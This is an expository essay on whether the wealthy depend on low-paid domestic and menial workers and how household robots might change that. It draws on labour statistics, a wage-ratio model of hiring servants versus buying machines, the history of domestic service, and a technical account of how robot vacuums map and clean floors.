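# Robots, Domestic and Menial Labour, and Whether the Rich Depend on Poor Workers

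## The work, the people who do it, and the claim that the rich depend on them

Household robots do cleaning, cooking, laundry and other physical chores. Related machines do similar work in hotels, hospitals and restaurants. People still do most of this work, either unpaid in their own homes or for wages well below the average. Writers since antiquity have argued from this that the rich depend on the poor, because without poor people nobody would scrub the floors. The usual reply, almost as old, is that machines could do the scrubbing. The dispute was hypothetical for most of its history, but it became practical when companies began to sell robot vacuums, automatic fryers and, more recently, robots meant to do many kinds of chores.

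### Menial work, domestic work, tasks and jobs

Menial labour is physical service work that is low-paid and low in status, such as cleaning, dishwashing and basic food preparation. The term describes how people rank the work and has no bearing on how hard it is. (The word comes from an Old French term for a household, and a "menial" was once simply a household servant.)

Convention 189 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, defines domestic work as work performed in or for a household, and a domestic worker as a person who does such work for an employer. Domestic and menial work only partly overlap. A hotel chambermaid does menial work that is not domestic, while a private cook is a domestic worker whose job may not be menial. The few private-household cooks on company payrolls have a median wage of $23.05 an hour, against $17.98 for restaurant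 cooks, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Counts of domestic workers also include nannies and home carers, whose main task is looking after a person.

Much of the same work is unpaid. In *The Automated Heart*, Hester (2024) estimates that unpaid work in the home makes up more than 45 per cent of all labour time in wealthy countries, and stresses how similar it is to the paid kind. The Covid-19 lockdowns showed this similarity when, within weeks, families took back the cooking, cleaning and childcare they had bought from others. A robot that washes up might therefore save its owner half an hour in one house and cost a cleaner half an hour's pay next door. Displacement means the loss of paid work to a machine, so the term applies only to the cleaner.

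A job is a set of tasks. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines a maid or housekeeping cleaner as someone who performs "any combination of light cleaning duties", including making beds, restocking linen and cleaning rooms and halls. Household help in India mainly sweeps, mops and washes dishes, according to The Core's *AI Comes For White Collar Jobs, Robots For Blue Collar Jobs*. A machine that mops takes over one task in either job, and a person still has to do the rest.

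Many domestic workers divide their hours among several clients, so they can lose income without losing a job. If a household cuts its cleaner from three hours to two, the cleaner earns a third less from that visit. The National Domestic Workers Alliance's *La Alianza Domestic Worker Surveys* (2026) covered 1,309 Spanish-speaking domestic workers in the United States between April and June 2026. Of these, 55% already had fewer hours than they wanted. Asked why they could not work more, 69% mentioned trouble finding clients.

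### How many people do it, and for what pay

The standard estimate is that there are 75.6 million domestic workers aged 15 and over worldwide. WIEGO, a research network on informal work, gives this figure in *Domestic workers worldwide*, which summarises a brief it prepared with the ILO from data on 155 countries and territories. The ILO published its estimates in 2021, and IDWF (2025), the international federation of domestic workers' unions, still used the same total, which includes 12 million migrants, or about one worker in six.

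Women make up 76.2% of domestic workers, according to ILO (2021). Domestic work accounts for a third of women's employment in the Arab States and 11.3% in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only 1.6% in Europe and Central Asia. The rich therefore do not depend on a large class of household servants in every region.

Pay for this work is low almost by definition, but it is hard to measure because so much of the work goes unrecorded. IDWF's *There is no Social Justice without Decent Work for Domestic Workers* (2024), drawing on ILO figures, puts domestic workers' earnings at about half the average monthly wage of other workers. Among domestic workers, 81.2% work informally and 46% have no legal right to a minimum wage.

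The United States has better statistics, although no single survey covers everyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about jobs and wages, but this survey leaves out private households and the self-employed. The bureau also surveys households about who works and in what occupation. *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* gives the household results for 2025. The table shows figures from both surveys.

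| Occupation | Jobs reported by employers, May 2025 | Median hourly pay | People reported by households, 2025 | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 860,670 | $17.07 | 1,392,000 | 86.4% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 2,209,760 | $17.71 | 2,341,000 | 36.2% |
| Food preparation workers | 893,600 | $16.98 | 930,000 | 56.8% |
| Dishwashers | 477,450 | $16.73 | 245,000 | 23.0% |
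| Fast-food and counter workers | 3,854,050 | $15.00 | 959,000 | 65.7% |

The median wage for all American jobs was $24.51 an hour. A maid on a company payroll earned about 70% of that, and a fast-food worker about 61%. By employers' count, these five occupations account for 8.3 million jobs, roughly one in nineteen American jobs.

Households report half a million more maids than employers do, as one would expect if many cleaners work for themselves or directly for a family. But households report only a quarter as many fast-food and counter workers as employers do, and that gap of three million people can hardly be real. The two surveys probably put similar jobs under different headings. Forecasts of how many such jobs robots will take therefore depend on which count is used.

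Servants employed directly by a family are a small group by comparison. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 580,000 wage and salary workers in private households in 2025 and 649,000 in 2024, though a change in population estimates and a missing month of data make the two years hard to compare. The Economic Policy Institute's *Domestic workers face poor wages and working conditions* uses a broader definition and counts 2.3 million domestic workers, including carers and nannies. Women make up 88.1% of that total. The typical domestic worker earned $20,926 in 2023, or 44% of the $47,270 that other workers earned.

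Part of that gap probably comes from differences in hours worked. In an earlier Economic Policy Institute chartbook, with data to 2021, domestic workers earned $13.79 an hour, 63% of the $21.76 earned by other workers. Even compared with workers of similar demographic background, they earned 75 cents for every dollar. In the National Domestic Workers Alliance's 2026 survey, 43% of respondents earned $14 an hour or less and only 15% had a written contract. The Alliance recruited respondents largely through Facebook messages to people already on its list, so the sample cannot be taken to represent all domestic workers, but it includes people whom the Bureau's wage survey leaves out.

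Immigrants do a large share of this work, but not most of it. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Foreign-Born Workers* (2026) gives the occupations of foreign-born and native-born workers in 2025. Its percentages imply that immigrants held about 38% of jobs in cleaning and grounds maintenance and 23% of those in food preparation and serving, while making up 19.1% of the labour force. Immigrants were close to half of the women in cleaning and grounds maintenance, few of whom are gardeners.

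Estimates for India show how uncertain the world total is. The Ministry of Labour and Employment (2019) told parliament that private households employed 3.9 million workers, a figure from a 2011–12 survey. The Core cites official statistics that put the number at 4.75 million. Other estimates are many times higher, and SPRF's *Domestic Workers in India* (2024) describes where some of them come from. In 2010 a labour minister reasoned that a country with 30 million white-collar workers must have more than 15 million domestic workers. Figures from non-governmental organisations go above 50 million.

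A government register has since made India's official count look even less plausible. By July 2023, 28.1 million domestic and household workers had signed up on e-Shram, a national database of informal workers, according to the Ministry of Labour and Employment. That is roughly six or seven times the official figures. People choose their own occupation when they register, and the category may be loose, but an error that large would be surprising. The government conceded a "dearth of data" when it launched India's first national survey of domestic workers, according to the ministry's *Shri Bhupender Yadav flags off first ever All India Survey* (2021). In July 2024, members of parliament were still asking why the survey was late. If the register is roughly right, and the ILO relied on India's official surveys, the world has about 20 million more domestic workers than the usual total.

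### Three kinds of machine

A single-task robot does one job in a setting that its makers know in advance. A basic robot vacuum needs little more than a way to turn when it bumps into furniture and a sensor to keep it from falling downstairs. It doesn't have to work out what objects are for. An automatic fryer's task is even simpler because the baskets and oil are always in the same place. Washing machines and dishwashers do a comparable job, although few people would call them robots, and a person has to load and empty them.

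A general household robot is meant to do many different chores in homes that are new to it. To clear a dinner table, for example, it must distinguish a glass from a vase and a half-full glass from an empty one, grip the glass firmly enough to lift it without breaking it, find and open the dishwasher, and fit the glass in beside whatever is already there. If the glass slips, the robot has to detect this and respond sensibly. A human shape is neither necessary nor sufficient for this work. The Core reports the roboticist Maya Cakmak's explanation that the shape is attractive because a machine matching people in both form and function could take over their jobs without anyone having to rebuild the surroundings.

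Teleoperation is control of a robot by a person at a distance, who watches through its cameras and moves its arms. The same robot can be teleoperated at some times and run by itself at others, or work alone until it gets stuck and needs a person's help. People in the home may not see the difference, but it matters a great deal to the question of who depends on whom. A robot under constant remote control needs an hour of human labour for every hour of housework, and the operator may live in a much poorer country.

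Some home robots offer company and reminders but do no housework. Hester describes Jibo, a talking tabletop companion that shipped in 2017 for $900, and Amazon's Astro, a digital assistant on wheels.

### What the rich are supposed to need

As recently as June 2026, HOME (2026), a charity for migrant workers in Singapore, wrote of the country's "dependence on more than 300,000 migrant domestic workers" for household work and care. The phrase leaves open what exactly Singaporean families depend on. They might need somebody to do the work, or somebody who will do it cheaply, or they might want a person in the role for its own sake. Each of these claims has a different history, and a robot would have to do something different to disprove each one.

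The plainest reading of the claim is that the rich need someone to do the work, whatever the wage. Its classic statement is in Book I of Aristotle's *Politics*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle treats the slave as a living tool that can use other tools, and then imagines tools that need no user. If each tool could do its work on command, or by anticipating what was wanted, like the self-moving tripods that Homer gives to the god Hephaestus, he argues, then shuttles would weave by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. In context, the passage explains why households have slaves, though readers now tend to take it as a prophecy of automation. Aristotle also defends slavery by claiming that some people are slaves by nature, an argument that does not depend on what tools can do.

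In *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891), Oscar Wilde agreed with the Greeks that civilisation requires slaves, since culture needs leisure and somebody must do the "ugly, horrible, uninteresting work". But he thought human slavery was wrong, so the slaves should be machines. His example of menial labour was sweeping a slushy street crossing for eight hours in an east wind. Wilde also insisted that the machines must belong to everyone, a condition that people who quote the essay often omit. Under private ownership, he wrote, one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred, and the five hundred go hungry.

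To end the need for labour, robots would have to do all the tasks, including the awkward ones that single-task machines leave undone, and do them without a remote operator, who is still a worker. How much of the labour behind the robots should count is open to argument. A household may have no servants but still rely on people in factories and repair shops to keep its robots running. Whether a fully automated economy could do without those people too is a larger question than whether robots can do housework.

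A narrower claim is that the rich need cheap labour, and can have the work done only because other people are much poorer. Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician and satirist who lived in London, was unusually frank about this. In an essay on charity schools, added to *The Fable of the Bees* in 1723, he wrote that in a country without slavery "the surest wealth consists in a multitude of laborious poor". He argued that hard and dirty work has to be done, and that nobody who can make a living another way will do it. He therefore opposed schooling for poor children, because it would give them other prospects, and complained of London footmen who had banded together to refuse service below a set wage. He worried more about the wages and willingness of workers than about their number. Economists have since put the point in terms of the gap between the hourly pay of the person who hires and that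 of the person hired.

The claim that the rich depend on poor workers would fail if well-off households could afford robots to do their domestic work, even robots that cost more than a maid. Those households could then get the work done even if no one were poor enough to do it cheaply. Employers would have reason to let the maid go once a robot cost less than her wage, but that is a separate matter. A robot that is affordable only because its remote operators earn very little would not count against the claim, because the household would still need cheap labour, only outside the house.

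On the third reading, the rich need deference. They want to be served by people, so a machine is no substitute however well it cleans. The American sociologist Herbert Gans came close to this view in his 1972 essay "The Positive Functions of Poverty", which lists fifteen ways in which poverty is useful to people who are not poor. Several concern labour. The poor do society's "dirty work", for example, and low-paid domestics free their employers for other pursuits. Gans thought that machines or better-paid workers could take over the dirty work, at some cost to the affluent. But his list also includes status, since better-off people can measure their own standing against those at the bottom. Gans did not defend poverty, and he wrote partly to show that analysing how it is useful to others need not lead to an argument for keeping it.

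Ranking above someone is not quite the same as being served by them. Thorstein Veblen, the American economist who coined the phrase "conspicuous consumption", connected status to service more closely in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He argued that servants are useful chiefly as evidence that their master can afford to keep them, which makes a footman with little to do better evidence than a busy one.

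The claim that the rich need deference would fail if rich households could choose between a capable robot and a capable person, at similar cost and with similar results, and mostly chose the robot. It would also fail if owning a robot came to confer the standing that keeping a servant once did. It would hold if these households kept hiring people for work that their robots could do. Better grasping or navigation would not by itself disprove the claim.

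## How wage gaps decide who does the housework

A household that wants clean floors can mop them itself, pay someone to do it, or buy a machine. Economists usually treat this choice as a question of what an hour of a person's time is worth. In the theory that Jacob Mincer and Gary Becker developed in the 1960s, an hour of mopping costs a person what they could have earned in that hour. A lawyer may mop as well as a cleaner but gives up more money by doing it, so lawyers should hire cleaners. How much housework they buy depends on the wage ratio, which is the employer's hourly pay divided by the worker's.

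*Automation and the fall and rise of the servant economy* (Krenz and Strulik, 2025) adds machines to the choice. It calibrates a model to the United States from 1900 to 2020 to explain why servants became rare in American homes and why they later returned. In the model, a servant is anyone a household pays to do its chores.

### Machines, servants and own work

In the model, high-skilled households earn w_H an hour and low-skilled households earn w_L. A high-skilled household can hire a low-skilled person as a servant. An index i ranks chores from most to least suitable for an outsider. Mopping might be near i = 0, while sorting through a child's outgrown clothes would be much higher because it takes some knowledge of the child.

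A servant is cheaper than the household's own time for every chore up to the threshold

I_s = A_s(w_H/w_L) − 1

where A_s is the productivity of servants at housework. If A_s is 1 and both sides earn the same wage, I_s is zero and nobody hires anybody. Servants who worked twice as fast as their employers (A_s = 2) would find customers even in a society with equal wages, much as people hire plumbers who earn as much as they do.

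Machines are cheaper than servants up to the threshold

I_z = (A_z·w_L/ψ − A_s) / (α·A_s − A_z·w_L/ψ)

Here A_z is the productivity of machines and ψ (psi) is the cost of a machine. The parameter α, which is greater than 1, sets how much more steeply costs rise for machines than for servants as chores get harder. A_z·w_L/ψ measures how cost-effective a machine is compared with a servant. It rises when machines improve or get cheaper, or when servants' pay goes up. The formula holds while this number lies between A_s and α·A_s. Below that range machines do no chores, and above it they are cheaper than servants at every chore.

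Both thresholds come from comparing costs. A chore that would take the household one hour costs it w_H. A servant does the same chore for w_L(1 + i)/A_s, and a machine does it for ψ(1 + αi)/A_z. Setting the household's cost equal to the servant's gives I_s, and setting the servant's equal to the machine's gives I_z.

The employer's own wage, w_H, does not appear in I_z. A very rich household will hire help for more chores than a moderately well-off one, but on cost alone both should replace a servant with a machine at the same point. The servant's wage does matter, so the same robot at the same price could be worth buying in Oslo but not in Delhi.

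### A worked example

Suppose that A_s = 1, α = 1.3 and chores run from 0 (the easiest) to 1. The household earns $30 an hour and a servant earns $20, so the wage ratio is 1.5 and I_s is 0.5. A machine does the easiest chore for $19.05, slightly less than the servant charges, so A_z·w_L/ψ is 1.05 and I_z is 0.2. Machines therefore do chores 0 to 0.2, servants do chores 0.2 to 0.5, and the household does the rest.

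Now let the machine's cost fall by 87 cents to $18.18, which raises A_z·w_L/ψ to 1.10. Machines reach 0.5, and servants, who had been doing 30% of the household's chores, now do none. The household itself does as much as before.

This result holds wages fixed. In a real economy, the former servants would look for other work, which might push down pay for everyone with similar skills. The table shows what happens in the example if pay also changes.

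| Situation | Household's wage | Servant's wage | Machine's cost, easiest chore | Machines do | Servants do | Household does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $20 | $19.05 | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.50 | 0.50–1 |
| Cheaper machine | $30 | $20 | $18.18 | 0–0.50 | nothing | 0.50–1 |
| Cheaper machine, servants' pay 3% lower | $30 | $19.40 | $18.18 | 0–0.29 | 0.29–0.55 | 0.55–1 |
| Original machine, household's pay 20% higher | $36 | $20 | $19.05 | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.80 | 0.80–1 |

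A pay cut of 60 cents is enough to bring servants back for about a quarter of the chores, so better machines may harm servants mostly by lowering their pay rather than by replacing them. A raise for the household instead shifts some of the household's own chores to servants, without moving the line between the chores done by machines and those done by servants.

Real households are unlikely to be this sensitive to small changes. With α at 1.3, machines become less competitive with servants only slowly as chores get harder, so the two compete closely over the whole range. If α were 2, the machine's cost would have to fall to $15 before households stopped hiring servants. The result therefore depends heavily on how badly machines handle awkward chores.

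### How servants disappeared

Krenz and Strulik set out to explain why the number of servants per 100 American households fell from almost 12 in 1900 to 3.5 in 1950. The economist George Stigler's separate count, in *Routine Personal Services*, starts lower but ends at about the same level, with 94.3 servants per 1,000 families in 1900, 94.1 in 1910, 61.7 in 1920, 67.7 in 1930, 60.2 in 1940 and 34.4 in 1950. Britain began the century with about twice as many servants per family as the United States, and its number was falling before the First World War.

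Krenz and Strulik attribute the decline from 1900 to 1960 to automation in the home. In the example's terms, electric appliances raised A_z, lowered ψ and increased I_z until little work remained for servants.

A rise in servants' pay could have had the same effect. With the original machine, a 5% raise for the servant in the example lowers I_s to 0.43, raises I_z to 0.52 and puts the servant out of work. Milkman (2025) favours this kind of explanation in *How exceptional is the USA?*, pointing out that domestic employment fell sharply during the "Great Compression", the period of narrowing inequality from the 1930s to the mid-1970s. By the end of that period, some sociologists were calling domestic service obsolete.

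Neither account fits the dates perfectly. Stigler's figures fall by a third between 1910 and 1920 and by more than 40% between 1940 and 1950, but they hardly change between 1920 and 1940, when electricity and vacuum cleaners were reaching millions of American homes. Both steep falls came in decades with a world war, when factories and offices competed for the same women. Narrowing inequality cannot explain the fall before 1920. If a shortage of willing servants had been the only cause, their pay should have risen, but between 1900 and 1940 it rose little, if at all, relative to national income per worker. Appliances probably did reduce demand for servants, but the timing suggests that other jobs for women were a large part of the cause, especially in the 1940s.

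### Why housework did not shrink

If the list of chores is fixed, the model implies that once machines have replaced the servants, further improvements should start to save the household's own time. If the machine's cost in the example fell to $15, the household's share of the chores would fall from 50% to 23%. This contradicts another part of the record, because hours of housework in the United States barely changed in the first half of the century.

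Krenz and Strulik solve this by letting new chores appear. Suppose they appear at the hard end of the list, where neither machines nor servants are much use. If the list in the example grew from 1 to 1.27 while the machine's cost fell to $15, the household would have as much to do as at the start. Adding new chores lets the model reproduce a nearly constant split between paid work and housework up to 1960.

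In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that appliances changed who did the housework more than they reduced it. Many families had sent their washing out or paid a laundress, but once they had a washing machine, the wife did the laundry at home. Standards of cleanliness also rose, and as shops stopped delivering, driving to them became another chore.

The average also combines a fall in women's hours with a rise in men's. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that American women of prime working age spent about six fewer hours a week on home production in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve fewer by 2005. Men of the same ages spent thirteen more hours a week in 2005 than in 1900. Over the whole population, time per person rose slightly.

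This history weakens the simplest version of the dependence claim, that the rich need poorer people's labour. Most well-off American households lost their servants within two generations and still had clean clothes and hot dinners, because someone in the family, usually a woman, did the work without pay. They had needed poorer people only to avoid doing the housework themselves.

### The return of paid help

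According to Krenz and Strulik, automation began to increase demand for servants after 1960, because the machines that now mattered were in firms. These machines replaced low-skilled workers and widened the gap between w_H and w_L. A wider gap raises I_s, so high-skilled households hand over more of their chores to servants. If w_L also falls in absolute terms, household machines become a worse buy and I_z falls as well. Automation at work can therefore increase the number of servants, even though automation in the home can reduce it.

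Krenz and Strulik separate these forces by running counterfactual histories, in which they change automation, new household tasks or the gig economy one at a time and recalculate the rest. (An app that finds a cleaner in five minutes would most naturally count as a rise in A_s.) These experiments show how much each force contributes within the model, and they are only as reliable as its assumptions. Krenz and Strulik also run a more direct test on a panel of American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2020, and find support for separate links between automation and inequality and between inequality and the use of servants. But the panel covers only the last quarter of the period since 1960, when the return of servants was already well under way.

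The apparent size of the return depends on whom one counts. In 2025, American private households directly employed between four and five people per 1,000 households, far below Stigler's figure of 34 for 1950. Even the broader count of 2.3 million domestic workers comes to only about 18 per 1,000. Both counts miss some informal workers, but the error would have to be very large for the true figure to match the levels of 1900. Most of the growth has been in care and in services that people buy by the hour or by the meal, and live-in maids on a family's payroll did not return in large numbers.

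Milkman reports that domestic workers' share of American women's employment doubled between 1980 and 2012. But more than half of the country's paid domestic workers are now aides to old or disabled people, and the number of aides grew from 1.4 million in 2014 to more than 2.9 million in 2023. Public money pays for part of this care through Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. Demand for house cleaning has grown much more slowly. Much of the recent growth in domestic work therefore has little to do with professionals who don't want to do their own housework.

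### Evidence from spending, cities and countries

Mazzolari and Ragusa's *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets* (2013) examines the services Americans buy to save themselves housework, including cleaning, childcare, repairs, deliveries, personal care and restaurant meals. These services took 4.5% of total spending in households headed by a high-school dropout and 11% in households headed by someone with a doctorate. In 2005 the sector employed 25% of the worst-paid tenth of workers, up from 16% in 1980, and 1.6% of the best-paid tenth.

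Pay has a modest effect on how much a household spends on these services. When the man's hourly wage was 10% higher, the household spent about 0.1 percentage points more of its budget on them. In couples where both partners worked, the woman's wage had about twice the effect of the man's, presumably because the services mostly saved her time.

Mazzolari and Ragusa compared 242 metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2005 to find out whether top incomes create low-paid jobs. A simple comparison could mislead, because a large supply of cheap labour might itself make a city more unequal. They therefore predicted the rise in each city's top pay from the occupations of its best-paid tenth in 1980 and how much pay in those occupations later grew elsewhere. For example, a city with many bankers in 1980 would get a large predicted rise if bankers' pay rose sharply in other cities. This predicted rise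 has no obvious connection with the number of cleaners living nearby.

Mazzolari and Ragusa found that in cities where the best-paid tenth's share of wages grew by an extra four percentage points, hours worked in these services grew by an extra 8%. The figure was 16% after they adjusted for region and each city's starting conditions. In other local services, such as shops and health care, the effect was at most half as large and not statistically significant.

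Wage changes support the same conclusion. The same four-point rise was accompanied by a 1.2% fall in wages for the lowest-paid workers without a degree, except in home services, where their wages rose by 0.4%. If a larger supply of low-wage workers had caused the growth in home-service jobs, wages in those jobs should have fallen too. Rising top incomes seem to have drawn people into this work and slightly improved its pay relative to other jobs open to them.

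Mazzolari and Ragusa conclude that this channel explains about a third of the growth in such jobs among workers without a degree in the 1990s, and a tenth in the 1980s. These shares are less certain than the direction of the effect. Their published figures give only about 6% for the 1980s, and the standard error of the underlying estimate is more than half its size, so the data do not rule out an effect of zero.

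Other comparisons between places also link inequality to domestic work. In 1998, Milkman, Ellen Reese and Benita Roth compared American metropolitan areas and argued that more unequal places employ a larger share of women in domestic work. The sociologist Mignon Duffy compared cities again in 2020 and found that rates of domestic work closely followed economic polarisation, immigration and the racial make-up of the labour force, but had little to do with the number of people who needed care or the share of mothers in paid work. In Merita Jokela's study of 74 countries, as described by Milkman, income inequality was the best predictor of how common domestic work was. The share of migrants in the population was a weaker predictor, and the share of old people made no significant difference once Jokela controlled for other factors.

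This finding is compatible with the boom in care for the elderly. Even if inequality explains why Brazil has more domestic workers than Sweden, an ageing population can still increase the number of carers in the United States from one decade to the next.

Schneider and Hastings, in *Income Inequality and Household Labor*, combined American diaries of how people spent their time from 2003 to 2013 with state figures on inequality. Women with more education or higher incomes did less housework than other women, and the difference was larger in more unequal areas. In the version published in 2017, they propose that inequality affects whether women can pay others to do the work.

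Inequality among women has grown. Milkman reports that between 1979 and 2017, the real hourly earnings of white women at the 90th percentile rose by 59%, while the earnings of Black and Latina women at the 10th percentile fell by 3% and 8% respectively. The ratio between the wages of a woman in the better-paid group and those of a woman she might hire from the worse-paid groups therefore grew by roughly two-thirds.

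### What a maid costs in Mexico and in Britain

The economist Paul Segal (2023), in *Maids*, describes a Mexican friend, an academic at a private university, who could hire a full-time maid for about 20% of his take-home pay. Segal had a comparable job in Britain and would have had to spend a little over 40% of his salary. If a maid works about as many hours as her employer, these shares imply that the employer earns roughly 5 times her wage in Mexico and 2.5 times in Britain.

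The maid in Mexico was well paid by local standards. She earned more than nearly 90% of Mexican workers, while her employer fell just short of the top 1%. Her wage was low only relative to his, and the wage ratio measures that difference.

Segal's figures also show that the worked example overstates how readily people hire. With A_s at 1, a household would hire help for every chore between 0 and 1 at any wage ratio above 2, so British academics would do no chores themselves. A lower A_s is more realistic, because employers have to find servants, explain the work, trust them with the house keys and pay them out of taxed income. If A_s were 0.5, the British academic would hire help for the easiest quarter of the chores, and the Mexican one for all of them.

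Governments can change the ratio that employers face without changing anyone's pay. According to Segal, 22% of Belgian households pay for some domestic work, the highest share among the few countries for which he and his colleague Marion Lieutaud had data. Belgium is not especially unequal, but its government pays a large part of the bill. A subsidy of one third turns a wage ratio of 1 into an effective ratio of 1.5, which in the example is enough to hire a servant for half the chores if no machine is cheaper. The typical Belgian customer buys only a few hours a week, and about 10% of households in the poorest tenth buy some.

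Belgium is therefore an exception to the claim that the rich need cheap labour, at least for a few hours of cleaning. Households there can buy help from people who are not much poorer than they are, as long as taxpayers cover the difference. But Milkman cites research on similar subsidies across Europe which found that wealthier households benefited most, and that many of them would have hired someone anyway.

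### Where the model falls short

The model explains hiring by pay and productivity, but people also took domestic work because other employers would not hire them. For much of the twentieth century, racial discrimination kept Black women in the American South out of most other jobs. Their wages as servants reflected that exclusion as well as their skills. A lower w_L can represent the exclusion in the model, but w_L then depends on a social rule that could change without any new machine. Duffy's finding that domestic work follows the racial make-up of the labour force suggests that such rules still matter.

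Treating the household as a single earner with a single wage also causes problems. Milkman points to research on wealthy American families in which the wife has no job but paid help has become routine. The family loses no wages when she does housework, so under the model she should do more of it. She may value her free time highly, or the family may want staff for other reasons, including status and deference, which the model leaves out.

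People are also unwilling to hand over some chores at any price. In *Hiring help for the home*, Kornrich asks whether American women who took paid jobs in the twentieth century used their earnings to buy replacements for their own housework. He argues that housework has been difficult to replace because it carries emotional meaning and is part of family relationships. Parents may want to cook a child's birthday dinner even if a caterer would cost less than their time. Placing such chores high on the list indexed by i can allow for this, but i then measures attachment as well as difficulty, and a better robot would reduce only the difficulty.

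Finally, the model's thresholds apply only to machines that finish a chore by themselves, whereas most household appliances have needed a person throughout. The vacuum cleaners that spread in the 1920s, for example, made sweeping faster for whoever pushed them, whether maid or employer. Such appliances raise both A_s and the productivity of the household's own work, so they could increase or reduce hiring.

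## Cleaning and laundry machines

Unlike the vacuum cleaners of the 1920s, a robot vacuum works without a person operating it, although objects such as phone cables can jam it. People now buy more than twenty million robot vacuums a year. They provide more evidence than any other household robot about what happens when a machine takes over part of a cleaner's work.

### How a robot vacuum cleans a floor

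A robot vacuum starts by measuring how far away things are, and many models do this with laser light, a method called lidar. One kind of lidar times how long a pulse of light takes to reflect back. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 20 nanoseconds has gone to a wall three metres away and back. The Roborock Saros Z70, which the product-testing company RTINGS examined in its *Roborock Saros Z70 Robot Vacuum Review* (2025), has three lidar sensors set into its body and a camera at the front.

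To turn these measurements into a map, the robot has to know where it is, but it needs a map to work that out. Engineers call the solution simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. The robot drives a short way and estimates its new position from how far its wheels have turned. It then shifts that estimate until the latest laser readings line up with the walls already on the map, adds the new readings and drives on. Without this correction, small errors would soon ruin the map. A heading error of one degree puts the robot almost nine centimetres off course after five metres.

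A common type of map divides the floor into small squares and stores the odds that something occupies each one. Each sensor reading multiplies those odds by some factor. Suppose a square starts at even odds, and each laser echo from it multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 7/3. After three echoes the odds are 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If the echoes came from someone's legs, later readings will lower the odds again once that person has left the room.

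The robot can now plan a path that covers the floor. A standard method is to divide the open area into simple shapes, such as the spaces on either side of a kitchen island, and clean each in parallel strips. One setting on the Z70 runs the strips along the longest wall so that the robot makes fewer U-turns. In a room of four metres by five, a brush 20 centimetres wide needs 20 strips of five metres, or 100 metres of driving. At 30 centimetres a second, this takes just under six minutes, not counting the turns.

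The first Roombas, which the American company iRobot launched in 2002, had no map and relied largely on bumping into things and turning away. If a robot's passes fall at random, the share of the floor it misses is roughly

e^(−wL/A)

where w is the width of the brush, L the distance driven and A the area of the room. In the same room, 100 metres of random driving leaves 37% of the floor untouched, and the robot has to drive 300 metres to get that down to 5%. A map therefore saves about two-thirds of the driving, and the battery charge that goes with it.

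A map made last week doesn't show a shoe dropped this morning. Distance sensors can detect that something is in the way, and a camera with image-recognition software can often identify it, which helps the robot determine how close to go. It can brush past a table leg but should keep well clear of dog mess. The RTINGS review found that the Z70 avoided pet waste and recognised floor-length mirrors, which can cause a laser to measure a room that isn't there. But it got stuck on USB cables and rug tassels, and it kept so far from chairs with horizontal legs that it didn't clean underneath them. Roboticists call it an intervention when a person has to help a robot, for example by pulling a tassel out of its brush.

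When the robot finishes or runs low on power, it drives back to its dock. The Z70's dock sucks the dust out of the robot, refills its water tank, washes the mop pads at 80°C and dries them with warm air. The owner still has to change the dust bag about every seven weeks, pour away the dirty water, top up the clean water, pull hair off the brush and wipe the sensors.

### Why floors are the easy part

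Floors suit robots because two coordinates and a heading are enough to describe where a robot is on a flat surface. The robot also has only one tool, which always points downwards and treats crumbs, dust and hair alike, so it can pick things up without identifying them.

Mistakes also matter little, since a missed patch of floor harms nobody and the robot cleans again the next day. If it missed a random 5% of the floor each day, the chance of it missing a given spot two days in a row would be 1 in 400. But real misses are less random. On carpet, the Z70 retracts its side brush and leaves almost all the dirt along the walls and in the corners, so the same strip stays dirty until someone uses an ordinary vacuum cleaner.

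### Sales, a bankruptcy and a vacuum with an arm

Makers sold almost 34.2 million consumer service robots in 2025, 37% more than in 2024, according to a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). In 2024, robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of consumer sales, while makers sold only 536 robots for care at home, according to the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025).

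The federation strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's, because its sample of suppliers changes. Growth of 37% implies that about 25 million consumer robots were sold in 2024, but the earlier report gave 20.1 million for that year. Comparing the two reports would therefore give growth of 70%.

*Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, puts shipments of home cleaning robots at 32.72 million in 2025, up 20.1%. Nearly three-quarters, or about 24 million, were vacuums, and the rest were window cleaners, pool cleaners and lawn mowers. Sales counts don't show how many robots are still running. If a robot vacuum lasts four or five years, a rough guess based on recent sales is that 80 to 100 million are in use.

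iRobot, which made the robot vacuum a common household product, did not share in this growth. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, about two years after a planned merger with Amazon fell through. Michigan Public (2025) attributes its troubles to foreign rivals, heavy debt and new tariffs on Roombas made in Vietnam. iRobot owed nearly $100 million to its Chinese manufacturer, Picea, which took it over. The company still had revenue of about $682 million in 2024, according to Reuters' *Roomba Maker iRobot Files Bankruptcy on Tariff Impact* (2025), but cheaper competitors had reduced its profits.

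Sources disagree on how far iRobot had fallen. Liebergall (2025), in *Roomba bites the dust*, gave it 42% of the American market at the time of the filing. IDC ranked the Chinese company Roborock first in the United States and iRobot outside the top five worldwide. The American figures are hard to reconcile unless they cover different periods, or one measures sales in dollars and the other units sold.

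Under its new owner, iRobot launched five self-emptying Roombas in the United States in July 2026, all at $1,000 or less. Davis (2026) reported in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000* that the most expensive model has lidar, cameras and a dock that washes its mop. In September the company showed the Roomba Duo, which iRobot (2026) describes as its first "dual-unit" robot vacuum.

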